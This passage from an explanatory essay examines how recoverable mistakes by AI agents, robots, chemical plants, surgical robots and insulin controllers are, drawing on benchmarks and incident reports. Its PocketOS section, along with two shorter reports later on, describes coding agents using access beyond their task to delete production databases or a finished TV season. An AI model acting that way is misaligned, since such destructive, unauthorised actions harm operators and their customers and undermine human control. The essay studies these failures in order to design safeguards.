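- The agent's principal, meaning the person or account whose authority it acts under, can write them back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the wrong prices.

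A company can meet one of these conditions and miss the others. A log may contain every old price, but that doesn't help if the agent's owner has no right to edit the list. And if a customer has already ordered a $900 laptop for $90, putting the old price back doesn't cancel the order.

The paper turns these conditions into a five-level scale for what an agent is about to do.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
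|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changes | Reading a database | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The principal puts the saved state back before any outsider sees the change | Saving a new version of some code | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, reaches an acceptable state | Creating a database table, which can leave a small trace after deletion | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
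| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab that holds an unsaved draft | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works | Sending a customer list to a stranger | Never act alone |

The scale does not measure severity, and it puts changes to physical objects in R3, one level below disclosure. By this ranking, a robot that breaks a window has made a more recoverable mistake than an agent that emails a patient's test results to the wrong person. However, a robot that kills someone has also done something irreversible.

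### 536 tools

*Can You Undo It?* includes a registry that applies the scale to 536 tools from 20 servers. The servers use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other programs. Of the 536 tools, 333 change nothing. Of the 203 that do change something, 115 (57%) are in R4 and only 31 (15%) are in R1.

These figures seem to weaken the claim that people can easily roll back software errors, but they probably overstate the problem. A tool's class is based on the worst thing it can do, so one that can run any database command counts as R4 even if its users mostly make small corrections. The registry also doesn't show how often agents use each tool.

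The labels are drafts that AI helped to write. Shaad Sufi, one of the paper's two authors, reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and settled on a rating for 148. Only 75 of those ratings matched the registry. Sufi rated 67 tools as harder to undo than the registry did and six as easier, and kept one of the 31 R1 tools in that class. According to the paper, this review was not an independent check and doesn't measure how accurate the labels are. Some of the disagreement was about what counts as an outsider seeing a change. If an agent moves a meeting and the calendar automatically notifies a client, a strict reviewer would say that nobody can fully undo the change.

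### When a backup erases someone's work

Restoring a saved copy can itself cause damage. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent edited a text file, a colleague edited the same file, and a program then tried three ways of removing the agent's edit.

In all eight trials where a colleague edited the file after the agent, restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's mistake and the colleague's work. A second method restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, so it left both the colleague's work and the mistake in place. The third method, a three-way merge, compared the saved file, the agent's version and the current version. It removed the mistake and kept the colleague's work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it changed nothing and left the decision to a person.

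Undoing an agent's change to a database could also erase someone else's work. If an agent created a table, someone added a row and a program then deleted the table to undo the agent's action, the database returned to exactly its earlier state, but the new row was lost. A test that checked only for the earlier state would count this as a perfect recovery. With Git, which programmers use to track versions of code, a standard undo command took back a colleague's later version and left the agent's in place.

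These were small, hand-picked tests (the eight file trials used four nearly identical files), so they don't show how often this happens. But they point to a problem with the physics view's example of an agent that corrects 10,000 customer addresses. If 40 customers have updated their own addresses since last night's backup, restoring the backup makes those 40 wrong again. The developer should instead restore an address only if it still has the value that the agent wrote. A similar rule worked in the paper's database tests, where it kept every later change.

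### Reversing a booking step by step

When nobody can restore the earlier state, the alternative is compensation, a later action that makes up for an error. In the 1980s, database researchers developed a systematic way to do this, called a saga. The developer pairs each step of a task with another that counteracts it. If the task fails, the program runs the counteracting steps in reverse order.

*Atomix* (2026) uses the example of an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then emails a confirmation. If the traveller can't go, the agent sends a correction, then cancels the car, the hotel and the flight, in that order. The order matters because later steps tend to depend on earlier ones. If the agent breaks down after cancelling the car, the traveller still has a flight and a hotel, which is a usable trip. If it cancelled the flight first and then broke down, the traveller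 would have a hotel and a car but no flight to get there.

Some effects may remain even when every cancellation works. The hotel may keep a fee, and the traveller's family may have read the first email and booked their own flights. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, call an effect that survives a cancelled task "residue". In their example, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel to save time. Each booking is valid, but together they are €100 over the limit. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the traveller has paid €900 for nothing.

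They use the term "phantom compensation" for cases in which an outsider has already reacted to the action being undone. For example, a company can successfully withdraw an offer after a supplier has bought materials to fulfil it, but the supplier is still left with the materials.

Compensating for a mistake also requires a new action. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that this action needs its own permissions and can fail, as when a refund goes to a closed account. If several agents work on the same records, reversing one agent's steps may require coordinating with the others, according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026).

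### When the agent doesn't know what happened

Before an agent can undo a payment, it has to find out whether the payment went through. Suppose it sends $1,200 and the connection drops before the bank confirms. If the agent tries again, it may pay twice. If it asks for a refund, it may get back money that it never sent. If it treats the payment as complete, the bill may stay unpaid.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond when an action takes effect but the confirmation never arrives. Without this fault, the agents completed 84% of tasks. On tasks they could normally complete, they recovered from the fault only 47% of the time. Agents that simply retried duplicated the action in 53% of trials.

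A payroll agent can attach a unique reference to each request to avoid paying people twice. In trials, such references stopped all duplicates at the three services that checked them, but most of the other services ignored them, and duplicates still occurred in 45% of trials overall. The main experiment used two small models, though commercial models also did much worse after the fault than without it. A better model would help only partly, because an agent can't find out what the bank did unless the bank offers a way to check.

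### Do agents repair their own mistakes?

A reversible error remains until someone reverses it. Few developers seem to have worked on reversing errors. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods and keep a memory, found that only 27 of 435 works included any rollback mechanism.

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) provides the best evidence on what agents do after an error. The researchers collected 129 errors that agents had made in simulated phone companies, banks and personal apps, and had 12 models continue from just after each one. They found a working repair for 57 of the errors, proved that none existed for 15, and couldn't tell whether one existed for the other 57.

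The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered from 16% of the errors it faced when it had no help and 27% when it was given a repair plan. These rates include errors that nobody could have fixed. With a plan, the best model recovered from 54% of the errors that had a known repair. Telling an agent that it had made an error, or even which action was wrong, made almost no difference for most models.

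Software may make this harder. A robot that drops a cup can often detect that its gripper is empty, but an agent that switches on roaming for the wrong phone line gets a success message. Agents can also complete a task without fixing the error, so a count of completed tasks would miss it. In Dokme and colleagues' tests on the set of personal apps, which used only open-weight models, 40 of the 84 successful runs left the original mistake in place, including duplicate payments.

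Dokme and colleagues also checked when errors became impossible to fix. In 14 of the 30 runs they analysed step by step, the error was still fixable at the end. In nine others, they could identify exactly when repair became impossible, and it was always at the wrong action itself. Only a check before the action could have helped in those nine runs, however quickly the error was detected afterwards.

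### The reversibility ratio

A company might want to know before it deploys an agent how much of the agent's work it could undo. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, propose a simple measure, the reversibility ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{tools that change nothing or have an exact inverse}}{\text{all tools available for the task}}$$

Suppose an office agent has 20 tools. Twelve only read, four edit private drafts, and four send emails or payments. The first 16 are reversible, so the share of reversible tools is 16/20, or 0.8. If R0 and R1 tools count as reversible, the share for the registry of 536 tools is 0.68.

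Zhai and colleagues argue that when a user changes an instruction partway through a task, the difficulty of adapting depends on which actions the agent has already taken, and that no improvement in the model can remove it. For example, a better planner can't unsend an email. This follows almost directly from their definitions, but it is useful in practice because it implies that developers who want an agent that is easier to correct should change its tools, for instance by adding a way to cancel actions.

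The experiment also tested how far back an agent should go when instructions change. Agents that went back only to the earliest conflicting action threw away an average of 0.8 completed steps, compared with 11.4 for agents that started again, and the quality of the results was about the same. All the tools were simulated, so the experiment doesn't account for how real hotels and banks respond to cancellations.

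The ratio is a weak guide to risk because it counts tools, not how the agent uses them. Zhai and colleagues claim that a run of $n$ steps will contain at least $(1-\rho)n$ costly actions on average, which would be four in 20 steps for the office agent. That holds only if the agent uses the average costly tool at least as often as the average other tool. An agent that reads 19 files and sends one email has taken only one costly action in 20 steps, but that action can still do serious harm if the email contains the company's payroll.

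Scoring a plan by its least reversible step avoids this problem. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) does this with a program that blocks actions whose score is too low. The program improved average results in only eight of 18 combinations of model and task type, and stronger agents often did worse with it. These results mainly measure task success, so they don't show how much harm the program prevented.

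People also disagree about how to classify an action. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable, since the agent can send a correction, while *Can You Undo It?* puts messages to outsiders in R4. The right classification depends on the content of the message, because a correction is enough if the email gave the wrong meeting time but doesn't help if it leaked a medical record.

### PocketOS, April 2026

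PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test version of the software when it had a problem with its login details. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. The volume contained the live database, and the agent deleted it with one command, using an access key it had found in an unrelated file.

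The founder, Jer Crane, described the loss the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume. Crane's post included a written confession from the agent, which many news reports repeated, but the confession may not reflect why the agent deleted the data.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, later gave Railway's account, which changes several parts of the story.

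| Question | Crane's first account | Railway's later account |
|---|---|---|
| Was the data lost? | The newest usable backup was three months old | Railway recovered the database, and PocketOS had all its data back |
| What happened to the backups? | The same command deleted them | The command made them look unavailable, and Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere |
| Could PocketOS have used a weaker key? | No, every key had full access | Yes, but Railway hadn't made it obvious which kind to choose |

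Crane confirmed the recovery on 27 April (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026), and Railway told Live Science that it had restored the data (*'I violated every principle I was given'*). The dispute about access keys is harder for outsiders to settle, because each company has an interest in having its own version believed.

The length of the outage is uncertain. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) both give 30 hours, but in Crane's post, "30+ hours" is how long Railway had gone without saying whether it could recover the data. By then, PocketOS's customers were working again from the old backup, with three months of records missing. They may have been without those records for up to three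 days.

PocketOS got its data back, but only Railway could restore it. Another customer had deleted a volume in the same way on 13 April and asked whether Railway had a snapshot. A Railway employee replied in the support forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that such deletions were immediate and permanent. A company that read this reply would have had good reason to class such a deletion as irreversible.

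Recovering the data also didn't undo the disruption over the weekend. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Like the colleague's paragraph, anything the companies entered into the old backup after that was later work, so someone presumably had to merge it with the recovered data.

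*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that an agent running Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database it had mistaken for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. In October 2026, an agent with access to a television production's server reportedly wiped a finished season (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*).

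### Buying time before an action becomes final

Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours in case the owner changed their mind. Deletion commands sent by a program skipped this delay, and the agent had used one. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that such commands would have the same delay. This fits the protection view, since the safeguard was easy to provide and well understood, but Railway had not extended it to the commands that agents use.

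Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so a 48-hour delay would have been long enough. The same delay would not help with an error that went unnoticed for a week.

A delay can also work for messages. If a company holds its agent's emails for ten minutes, it can withdraw a wrong one before any outsider reads it. But people often discover such mistakes from the replies. In the earlier example of an agent that offers 10,000 customers a 90% discount, the first puzzled reply arrives after five minutes. If the company held the emails, no reply would come during the wait, so a person or a program would have to check them before they were sent.

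*Atomix* applies the same idea to whole tasks by making an agent's actions permanent only when a set of them is ready to go ahead together. Trofimov and Novikov note that this isn't always possible. For example, an agent negotiating a price has to make an offer before it can learn how the other side will respond.

### Office work that is as final as a broken bone

Some mistakes by text agents are as permanent as physical injuries:

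- Disclosure, such as emailing a patient's HIV result to the wrong address.
- Deleting the only copy of something. The PocketOS database survived because another copy existed beyond the agent's reach.
- Sending money to someone who won't return it, once the bank can no longer recall the payment.
- Anything that leads other people to act, such as an offer on which a supplier has relied or a false citation that gets a lawsuit permanently dismissed.

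Once someone outside the company has used a message or record, an agent's mistake in it can be more final than many physical mistakes, such as a broken plate, which the company can replace. Mistakes are easier to undo in the large remaining category of work, which includes drafts, private files and internal records that nobody outside has used. People can reverse these mistakes if they notice in time, keep a copy the agent can't delete and preserve the work colleagues have done since.

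Nobody has measured how large that category is. A company could take a random sample of 1,000 changes that its agents made, wait a day and try to reverse each one on a copy of its systems. It would count how many it could reverse exactly and how many it could only compensate for, and estimate what the rest would have cost if they had been wrong. If it could reverse nearly all of them without losing anyone's later work, the physics view would be right about software. If most of the failures involved a customer or supplier who had already seen the change, the results would favour the consequences view. If success depended mainly on whether somebody had set up a delay or an independent backup, the protection view would best explain the results.

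## Recovering from mistakes in robots, plants and patients

A company can sometimes restore a database exactly from a saved copy, but there is no such copy of a kitchen, a refinery or a patient. After a physical mistake, people and machines have to work forward from the state it left. On the physics view, this will usually be harder than restoring data, because the new state is partly unknown and may still be changing. Those who hold the protection view would reply that plants and hospitals have practised recovery for decades. On the consequences view, the difficulty depends on what the mistake changed.

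### From a dropped cup to a new grasp

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup to a shelf, and the cup slips out of its gripper 20 centimetres above the table. It lands a fifth of a second later. To recover, the robot has to:

1. Notice the drop, for instance because its fingers have closed further than the width of the cup.
2. Abandon the old plan. Otherwise the arm carries on to the shelf and carefully puts down nothing.
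3. Find the cup. It may have rolled behind the kettle, and a camera can't show whether the far side is cracked.
4. Clear the way, perhaps by moving the kettle.
5. Choose a new grasp, because the cup now lies on its side with the handle underneath.
6. Lift the cup slightly to test the grasp before carrying on.

A robot that gets each step right 90% of the time will recover from only 53% of its drops.

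These steps lead the robot to a different state from which it can finish the task, not back to the moment before the drop. *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies this standard to real robots. After each recovery, an AI model compares the scene with pictures from the start and judges whether the robot can try again. The objects don't have to be back in their original places.

### How often robots recover

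In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) tested four models on a cheap tabletop arm. The tasks were moving a pen, sorting coloured blocks, packing snacks into a box and putting a pen in a holder. They trained each model on 100 human demonstrations per task and then tested it 20 times on each task, for 320 trials in all.

The weakest model recovered from 1 of 31 failures (3%) and the strongest from 8 of 26 (31%). With so few failures, the strongest model's true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 50%. Together, the models recovered from 11 of 62 failures when packing snacks but only 1 of 39 when sorting blocks. The second step in the list above was a common problem. In 46% of the strongest model's failed trials, the robot continued as if a failed grasp had worked. The figure was 98% for ACT, an older type of model that learns only by imitation.

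How well a model recovers depends heavily on what the failure has changed. In *LIBERO-Recover*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,178 situations in which models had gone wrong on simulated household tasks, and sorted them into four levels. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the six models they tested, completes 94% to 98% of the same kinds of task from a normal start. The table shows its results after a failure, as a range across four groups of tasks.

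| What the failure changed | Example | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | The gripper missed an object, which stayed where it was | 39–57% |
| How the robot has to act | A juice carton fell over and needs a different grasp | 12–42% |
| The object itself | A bowl moved, and the robot has to put it right before continuing | 9–25% |
| Something else in the scene | Another object blocks the way to a wine bottle | 0–9% |

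In the wine-bottle example, a model kept reaching for the bottle and pushed the bowl in front of it into a worse position. Retrying is less useful when a failed attempt makes the next one harder. If a robot had a 30% chance of success on every attempt, it would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. If each failure halved the chance of success on the next attempt, that figure would fall to 48%.

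The researchers also took a failed attempt at stacking bowls, saved the simulator's state every 20 steps and restarted the model from each saved state. The model succeeded from the two states before the failure and from none of the later ones. Someone using a simulator could therefore rescue this task by reloading an earlier state, but a robot at a real table would have to finish the task from a later state, which the model could not do.

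Training on recoveries helped only a little. On the largest group of tasks, it raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate after a failure from 19.3% to 23.6%, but its success rate from a normal start fell from 94.5% to 91.6%. Models also recovered less often when they made more movements before looking at the scene again.

### Better training and better alarms

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, got larger gains by training robots on the kinds of mistake they actually make. They ran each task 100 times and measured, for example, how far and in which direction the gripper missed. They then created new failures with the same pattern and recorded how to correct them. While the robot works, a separate program checks the positions of the gripper, the object and the target at critical moments. If a position is wrong, the program sends the model an instruction to adjust or repeat the step.

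Average task success rose by 14.5 percentage points in simulation and 15.9 on real robots. The real tests used two arms and 100 trials per task, and success rose from 30.8% to 50.0% for one model and from 18.8% to 31.3% for the other. These figures count all finished tasks, including those in which nothing went wrong. In a separate simulated test that began with a failure, the best version recovered from 57.2% of simple failures, such as missed grasps, but only 21.2% of harder ones, such as dropped or tipped objects.

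The checking program took 0.24 seconds per check and was right 93.8% of the time. Replacing it with GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model from 2025, increased the time per check to 3.4 seconds and lowered accuracy to 71.4%. The faster program can help a robot pick up a cup, but even it is too slow to help catch a falling one, which would land before the check finished.

*RESETTLE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different alarm. The system runs the robot's model twice to generate the next movements, each time from a different random starting point. If the two results keep differing, the model's uncertainty is probably high, so the system looks up a similar moment in a successful demonstration, moves the arm one small step towards the position it had there, and returns control to the model. In one simulated run, this let the robot pick up a bowl it had dropped. On a real arm, with 20 trials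 per task, the average score rose from 66.7% to 78.8% for one model and from 86.3% to 92.9% for another.

This alarm can't detect a mistake that the model makes consistently. In several simulated runs, it stayed silent while the robot put butter down outside a basket, knocked a bowl out of place or picked up the wrong object. In another, a bowl hit a drawer and fell, and the alarm went off only after the arm had moved on. For one model, the alarm went off in at least 78% of failed runs under every type of disturbance, but for another model on a different set of tasks, the figure was 24%.

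Robots therefore share a weakness with the office agents that treated a wrong phone setting as a success. A camera image showing the butter on the table doesn't help if nothing in the system compares the image with the instruction.

People are still an important fallback. In *Recova*, a person takes over when no recovery works, and the robot later trains on what the person did. This training raised average success on four real tasks from 23.8% to 77.5%, and adding learned recoveries raised it to 87.5%. On one of the tasks, people took over in seven of eight attempts in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. Seven attempts are too few to show that the robot no longer needs help. A robot that needed help a third of the time would still have about a 6% chance of completing all seven alone.

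### What a tabletop leaves out

These experiments mostly use blocks, bowls, pens and toys. If the robot drops one, nobody gets hurt and the object is usually still within reach. If a robot in a home drops a glass, the broken pieces could cut a barefoot child, and the robot might not be able to pick them up.

The way researchers choose failures also makes recovery look more achievable than it is. LIBERO-Recover includes a situation only if some sequence of actions could still complete the task. This is sensible for a test of skill, but it excludes damage that makes the task impossible, such as a broken plate. The SecondChance tests of software agents, by contrast, kept errors that the researchers had proved could not be repaired.

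Like an office agent, a robot can finish its task but cause damage that is easy to miss. It might put a glass back on the shelf after spilling water that ruined a laptop.

The SO-101 arm is cheap and imprecise, and better hardware would probably fail less often. The low recovery rates are good evidence that today's models handle unfamiliar situations badly, but we can't infer much from them about how an expensive robot would do in five years.

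### When a plant trips

People have far more practice at recovering from mistakes in chemical plants than in household robots. If the cooling pump fails on the overheating reactor described earlier, the safety system "trips" the reactor, meaning it automatically shuts off the feed and starts emergency cooling. Several things then have to happen before production can resume.

First, operators have to remove the heat, because the chemicals already in the vessel keep reacting after the feed stops. If the pressure continues to rise, a relief valve vents some of the contents to a flare or a holding tank. Then engineers have to find out why the pump failed and whether the heat damaged anything. Overheated metal may look normal and still be weaker. The half-finished batch may be unusable or have set solid inside the vessel. Finally, operators restart the plant, taking it step by step through temperatures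 and pressures that are rare in normal use.

Suppose the batch was worth $40,000 and the plant loses $5,000 for each of the 36 hours it stands idle. The trip costs $220,000 even though every safeguard worked. But if a major fire would cost $350 million, tripping is still worthwhile whenever the chance of one is above about 1 in 1,600. An AI controller that learned mainly to avoid lost production could easily get this wrong, because it might run for years without seeing a fire.

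The $350 million figure comes from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Final Report Into 2023 Fire at the Marathon Renewables Facility* (2025), about an accident in Martinez, California. Workers were starting up a unit that makes renewable diesel when a metal tube in a heater ruptured. The escaping diesel and hydrogen caught fire, and one employee suffered third-degree burns over most of his face and body. The unit stayed shut for nearly a year, according to SAFTENG's *CSB Issues Final Report into 2023 Fire at a Renewables Facility*. By comparison, PocketOS, the company whose agent deleted its database, had its data back within about three days.

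Shutting down a plant can be as dangerous as starting it up. In April 2018, two vessels exploded at a refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, while workers were shutting down a unit for maintenance. Shrapnel flew more than 1,000 feet and punctured a tank, spilling 17,000 barrels of hot asphalt, which caught fire. Insurance Journal (2023) reports about $550 million in damage, 36 injured workers and the evacuation of 2,500 residents for fear of a hydrofluoric acid leak. No acid leaked, although Safety News Alert notes that the acid tank was closer to the explosion than the asphalt tank.

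*FCC Unit Explosion and Asphalt Fire at Husky Superior Refinery* (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2022) lists "transient operation safeguards" as its first safety issue. Transient operation is any time a process is outside its normal state, as it is during a shutdown. The lead investigator told Wisconsin Public Radio that the refinery lacked key safeguards for shutting the unit down safely. This matters for AI because a model trained on a plant's records will have seen thousands of hours of steady running and very few shutdowns.

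An upset can also get worse while people are trying to deal with it. In 2022, during an emergency at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, more than 23,000 pounds of naphtha, a flammable liquid, escaped from a pressurised vessel and ignited. Majid reports in *CSB releases final report on fatal bp-Husky Toledo refinery explosion* that an overflow of liquids contributed to the release. The fire killed two employees, who were brothers, and caused about $597 million in property damage, including loss of use (Insurance Journal, 2024).

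An accident at a plant may cost outsiders more than it costs the owner, and repairing the plant does not repay them. A 2015 explosion left a refinery in Torrance, California, running at limited capacity for more than a year. The resulting rise in petrol prices cost the state's motorists an estimated $2.4 billion, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB issues final report on 2015 FCC unit blast at ExxonMobil refinery*.

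The Chemical Safety Board investigates the worst accidents, and most trips end with only a lost batch, so these cases show how bad a failed recovery can be but not how often recovery fails. None of them involved an AI agent, but an AI running a plant through an upset would face the same problems.

### AI in control of a plant

The few public examples of AI running industrial equipment come from much calmer conditions. In 2022 Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, and the chemical company JSR reported that an AI had controlled part of a chemical plant for 35 consecutive days. It adjusted valves on a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. Operators had set these valves by hand because conventional controllers couldn't do it.

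Google has described the limits on such a system in more detail. In 2018 it said that an AI was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes, the AI took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose the best settings that met a list of safety constraints. Google added several layers of protection:

- The AI discarded any action whose result it couldn't predict with enough confidence.
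- The local control system checked each instruction against its own constraints before carrying it out.
- Engineers kept the AI within a narrower range than the equipment could handle, and accepted smaller energy savings as a result.
- Operators could take over at any time, and the cooling then went back to conventional rules.

The last two protections keep the AI from taking the building close to its temperature limit, so the fallback controller has a margin that the water company's old settings might lack.

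This supports the protection view for a steady process with a reliable fallback. But both accounts come from companies with a stake in the technology, and neither describes an AI restarting a plant after a trip. CISA and its partners advise keeping language models out of safety decisions, which would rule out using one for the most dangerous part of a restart.

### Gallbladders without a patient

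In surgery, too, a robot can fix small mistakes but not large ones. In 2025 researchers at Johns Hopkins University published an experiment in which a robot called SRT-H carried out part of a gallbladder removal on its own. It placed clips on the duct and the artery that connect the gallbladder to the body, then cut between the clips.

SRT-H uses two models. The first takes in camera images and produces the next instruction in ordinary words, such as an instruction to grab the duct. The second turns that instruction into movements. The first model can also produce corrections, such as an instruction to move the left arm further to the right. The robot learned both the steps and the corrections from recordings of people doing the procedure on pig organs.

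It completed all 17 steps on all eight gallbladders without human help. It corrected its own mistakes several times per operation, for example by trying again after its gripper missed. It recovered much better than the tabletop robots did, probably because it practised a single procedure and its training included corrections. But eight successes in a row show only that the failure rate is below about 31%, by the method used earlier for clean test runs.

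*Researchers Propose Six-Gate Safety Framework for Autonomous Healthcare Robots* (Nandi, 2026) reports that the pig gallbladders were also outside the body. They didn't bleed or move with breathing, and nobody had to watch for an infection a week later. A missed grip on such an organ delays the robot by a few seconds. In a living patient, the same slip could tear an artery, and the robot would have to find the source of the bleeding while blood covered the camera.

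Living animals are a harder test. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to remove the appendix from rabbits. They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary instruments, recorded 849 demonstrations on four live rabbits and then used the robot on four others. It completed three of the four operations, but with so few operations, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

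A surgeon had to tell the robot which phase of the operation it was in because the software meant to identify the phase from the video had failed with the camera used in these operations. First training the model on recordings from rabbit cadavers didn't change its decisions in the living animals. This is a reason for caution about the pig gallbladder results, although the robots and procedures are different.

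Yee and colleagues put their strictest protection just before the step that nobody can undo, when the robot cuts tissue with an electric current. The current flows only if five conditions hold: the model's signal to cut is strong enough, the signal occurs twice in a row, the jaws of the cutting instrument are closed, someone has armed the system, and an operator allows the cut. The robot can retry a missed grip without passing any of these checks.

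### Insulin that nobody can take back

Hundreds of thousands of people with diabetes already wear an automated insulin delivery system, which makes a decision of this kind every few minutes. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, usually every five minutes. A controller predicts how the level will change and sets how much insulin a small pump delivers. Like the blood-pressure controllers described earlier, most of these controllers use conventional formulas, though some of the formulas adapt to the user.

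Rapid-acting insulin starts to work after about 15 minutes, has its strongest effect after an hour or more, and keeps lowering glucose for several hours. If the controller gives too much, it can stop the pump, but it can't remove the insulin already in the body. A patient who is awake can take sugar to counter it, but one who has passed out needs glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver release its stored glucose. Glucagon works less well if those stores are low, for example after a long fast or heavy drinking.

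Here is how a false reading becomes an overdose. A simple rule for a correcting dose is

$$\text{dose} = \frac{G - G_{\text{target}}}{F}$$

where $G$ is the measured glucose, $G_{\text{target}}$ is the target and $F$ is how far one unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose. Suppose the target is 110 milligrams per decilitre and $F$ is 50. The true level is 120, so the right dose is 0.2 units. If the sensor reads 200 instead, the dose is 1.8 units, and the person's glucose will fall by 90, to about 30. That is low enough to cause a seizure. If one unit of insulin covers 10 grams of carbohydrate, countering the extra 1.6 units takes about 16 grams of sugar, or roughly half a can of a sugary drink.

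The remedy is cheap, but it depends on someone noticing. The sensor still shows a reassuring number, and the person may be asleep.

Designers therefore limit insulin before it is delivered. A controller typically gives a correction in small instalments, subtracts the insulin still active from earlier doses, and suspends delivery when it predicts low glucose. Suppose it can give at most 0.2 units every five minutes. If the false reading lasts 15 minutes, the person gets 0.6 units, and their glucose falls only to about 90, which is harmless. If it lasts 45 minutes, the instalments add up to the full 1.8 units, but the slower delivery leaves more time to notice the error.

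Sensors can be wrong for much longer than that. In November 2025 the FDA warned that some of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give false low readings over an extended period. Abbott had received reports of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths worldwide that might be linked to the problem. Many people use these sensors without an automated pump, so the figures don't show how often a controller made things worse.

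A falsely low glucose reading also creates the opposite danger. The controller gives too little insulin, or the wearer eats sugar to treat a low that doesn't exist, and glucose climbs for hours. Limiting the maximum dose doesn't help here. A minimum dose might, but it would be dangerous whenever the low was real. The better protection is a second measurement, such as a finger-prick test, when the reading doesn't match how the person feels. Like a safety system's own pressure sensor, the test doesn't rely on the sensor that may be wrong.

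### Repairable, compensable and final

In all these settings, some mistakes leave no lasting harm once someone has corrected them, and others can only be made up for.

| Setting | Repairable | Only compensable | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot | An unbroken cup on its side | A broken plate that the owner can replace | A burn that leaves a scar |
| Chemical plant | A trip that damages nothing and spoils no product | A lost batch or a burnt-out heater | A worker's death |
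| Surgery | A missed grip before any cut | A cut through the wrong duct, which a second operation may reconstruct | Brain damage from a stroke, as alleged in the TruDi cases |
| Insulin delivery | A wrong dose that the pump hasn't yet given | An overdose that someone counters with sugar | Brain damage or death after a long, severe low |

A mistake can move from one column to the next if nobody acts. The insulin overdose is easy to counter for the first half hour and may be fatal by morning. An overheating reactor first ruins the batch and then wrecks the plant. Most software mistakes don't get worse this way unless somebody outside relies on them, so the physics view is stronger on this point. It is also right that restoring a file is far more reliable than picking up a dropped bowl.

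But the table also fits the consequences view, because every row has something in every column. The protection view explains where the successful systems put their safeguards. The rabbit surgeons, the insulin designers and Google's engineers all accepted that some recoveries would fail, so they put limits on the actions that would have been hardest to recover from. This is easiest when engineers know in advance which actions those are. They can identify them more easily for a surgical robot, which has one cutting instrument, than for a household robot, which could break almost anything it picks up.

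A company with robots in homes could measure how much this matters by recording the next 1,000 failures, including those that no robot could have repaired. For each, it would note whether the robot noticed, what it restored, what stayed broken and how much time people spent on the rest. Comparing the results with the 1,000 office changes proposed earlier would show whether robots leave more damage unrepaired than office agents do. If they did so even for similarly serious mistakes, the physics view would be right about recovery. If most losses came from a few kinds of object or action for both kinds of agent, sorting by consequences would be more useful. If simple limits on those few actions would have prevented most of the loss, the protection view would be right that recovery matters less than precautions.

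## Correcting the same fault across a fleet

A company that replaces a broken plate or refunds a wrong payment has repaired one harm. If the fault behind it is still in the model, every robot or software agent running that model can repeat the mistake. To remove the cause, the company has to change the model, the software around it or the conditions in which it works, and then apply the change to every copy.

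On the physics view, correcting a shared fault is harder for physical machines than for text agents, because someone may have to visit the machines. On the protection view it is easier, because a regulator can order a fleet's owner to stop. On the consequences view, the amount of lasting harm the copies do before they are corrected matters most.

### Why copies fail together

Human drivers tend to make different mistakes, because one is tired and another has never seen the junction. Cars that run the same driving software have the same training and rules, so if one mishandles a situation, the others will often mishandle it in the same way.

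Suppose 100 driverless cars pass some roadworks every night, and each has a 1% chance of driving into the closed lane. On average, one car a night does so. If the failures are independent, seven or more cars will do it on only about one night in 14,000. Now suppose the software handles the usual layout of cones perfectly but always misreads an unusual one, which the road crew uses on one night in 100. On that night all 100 cars drive into the closed lane, and on the other 99 none do. The average is still one car a night, but the crew is in far more danger on the bad night than the average suggests.

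On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

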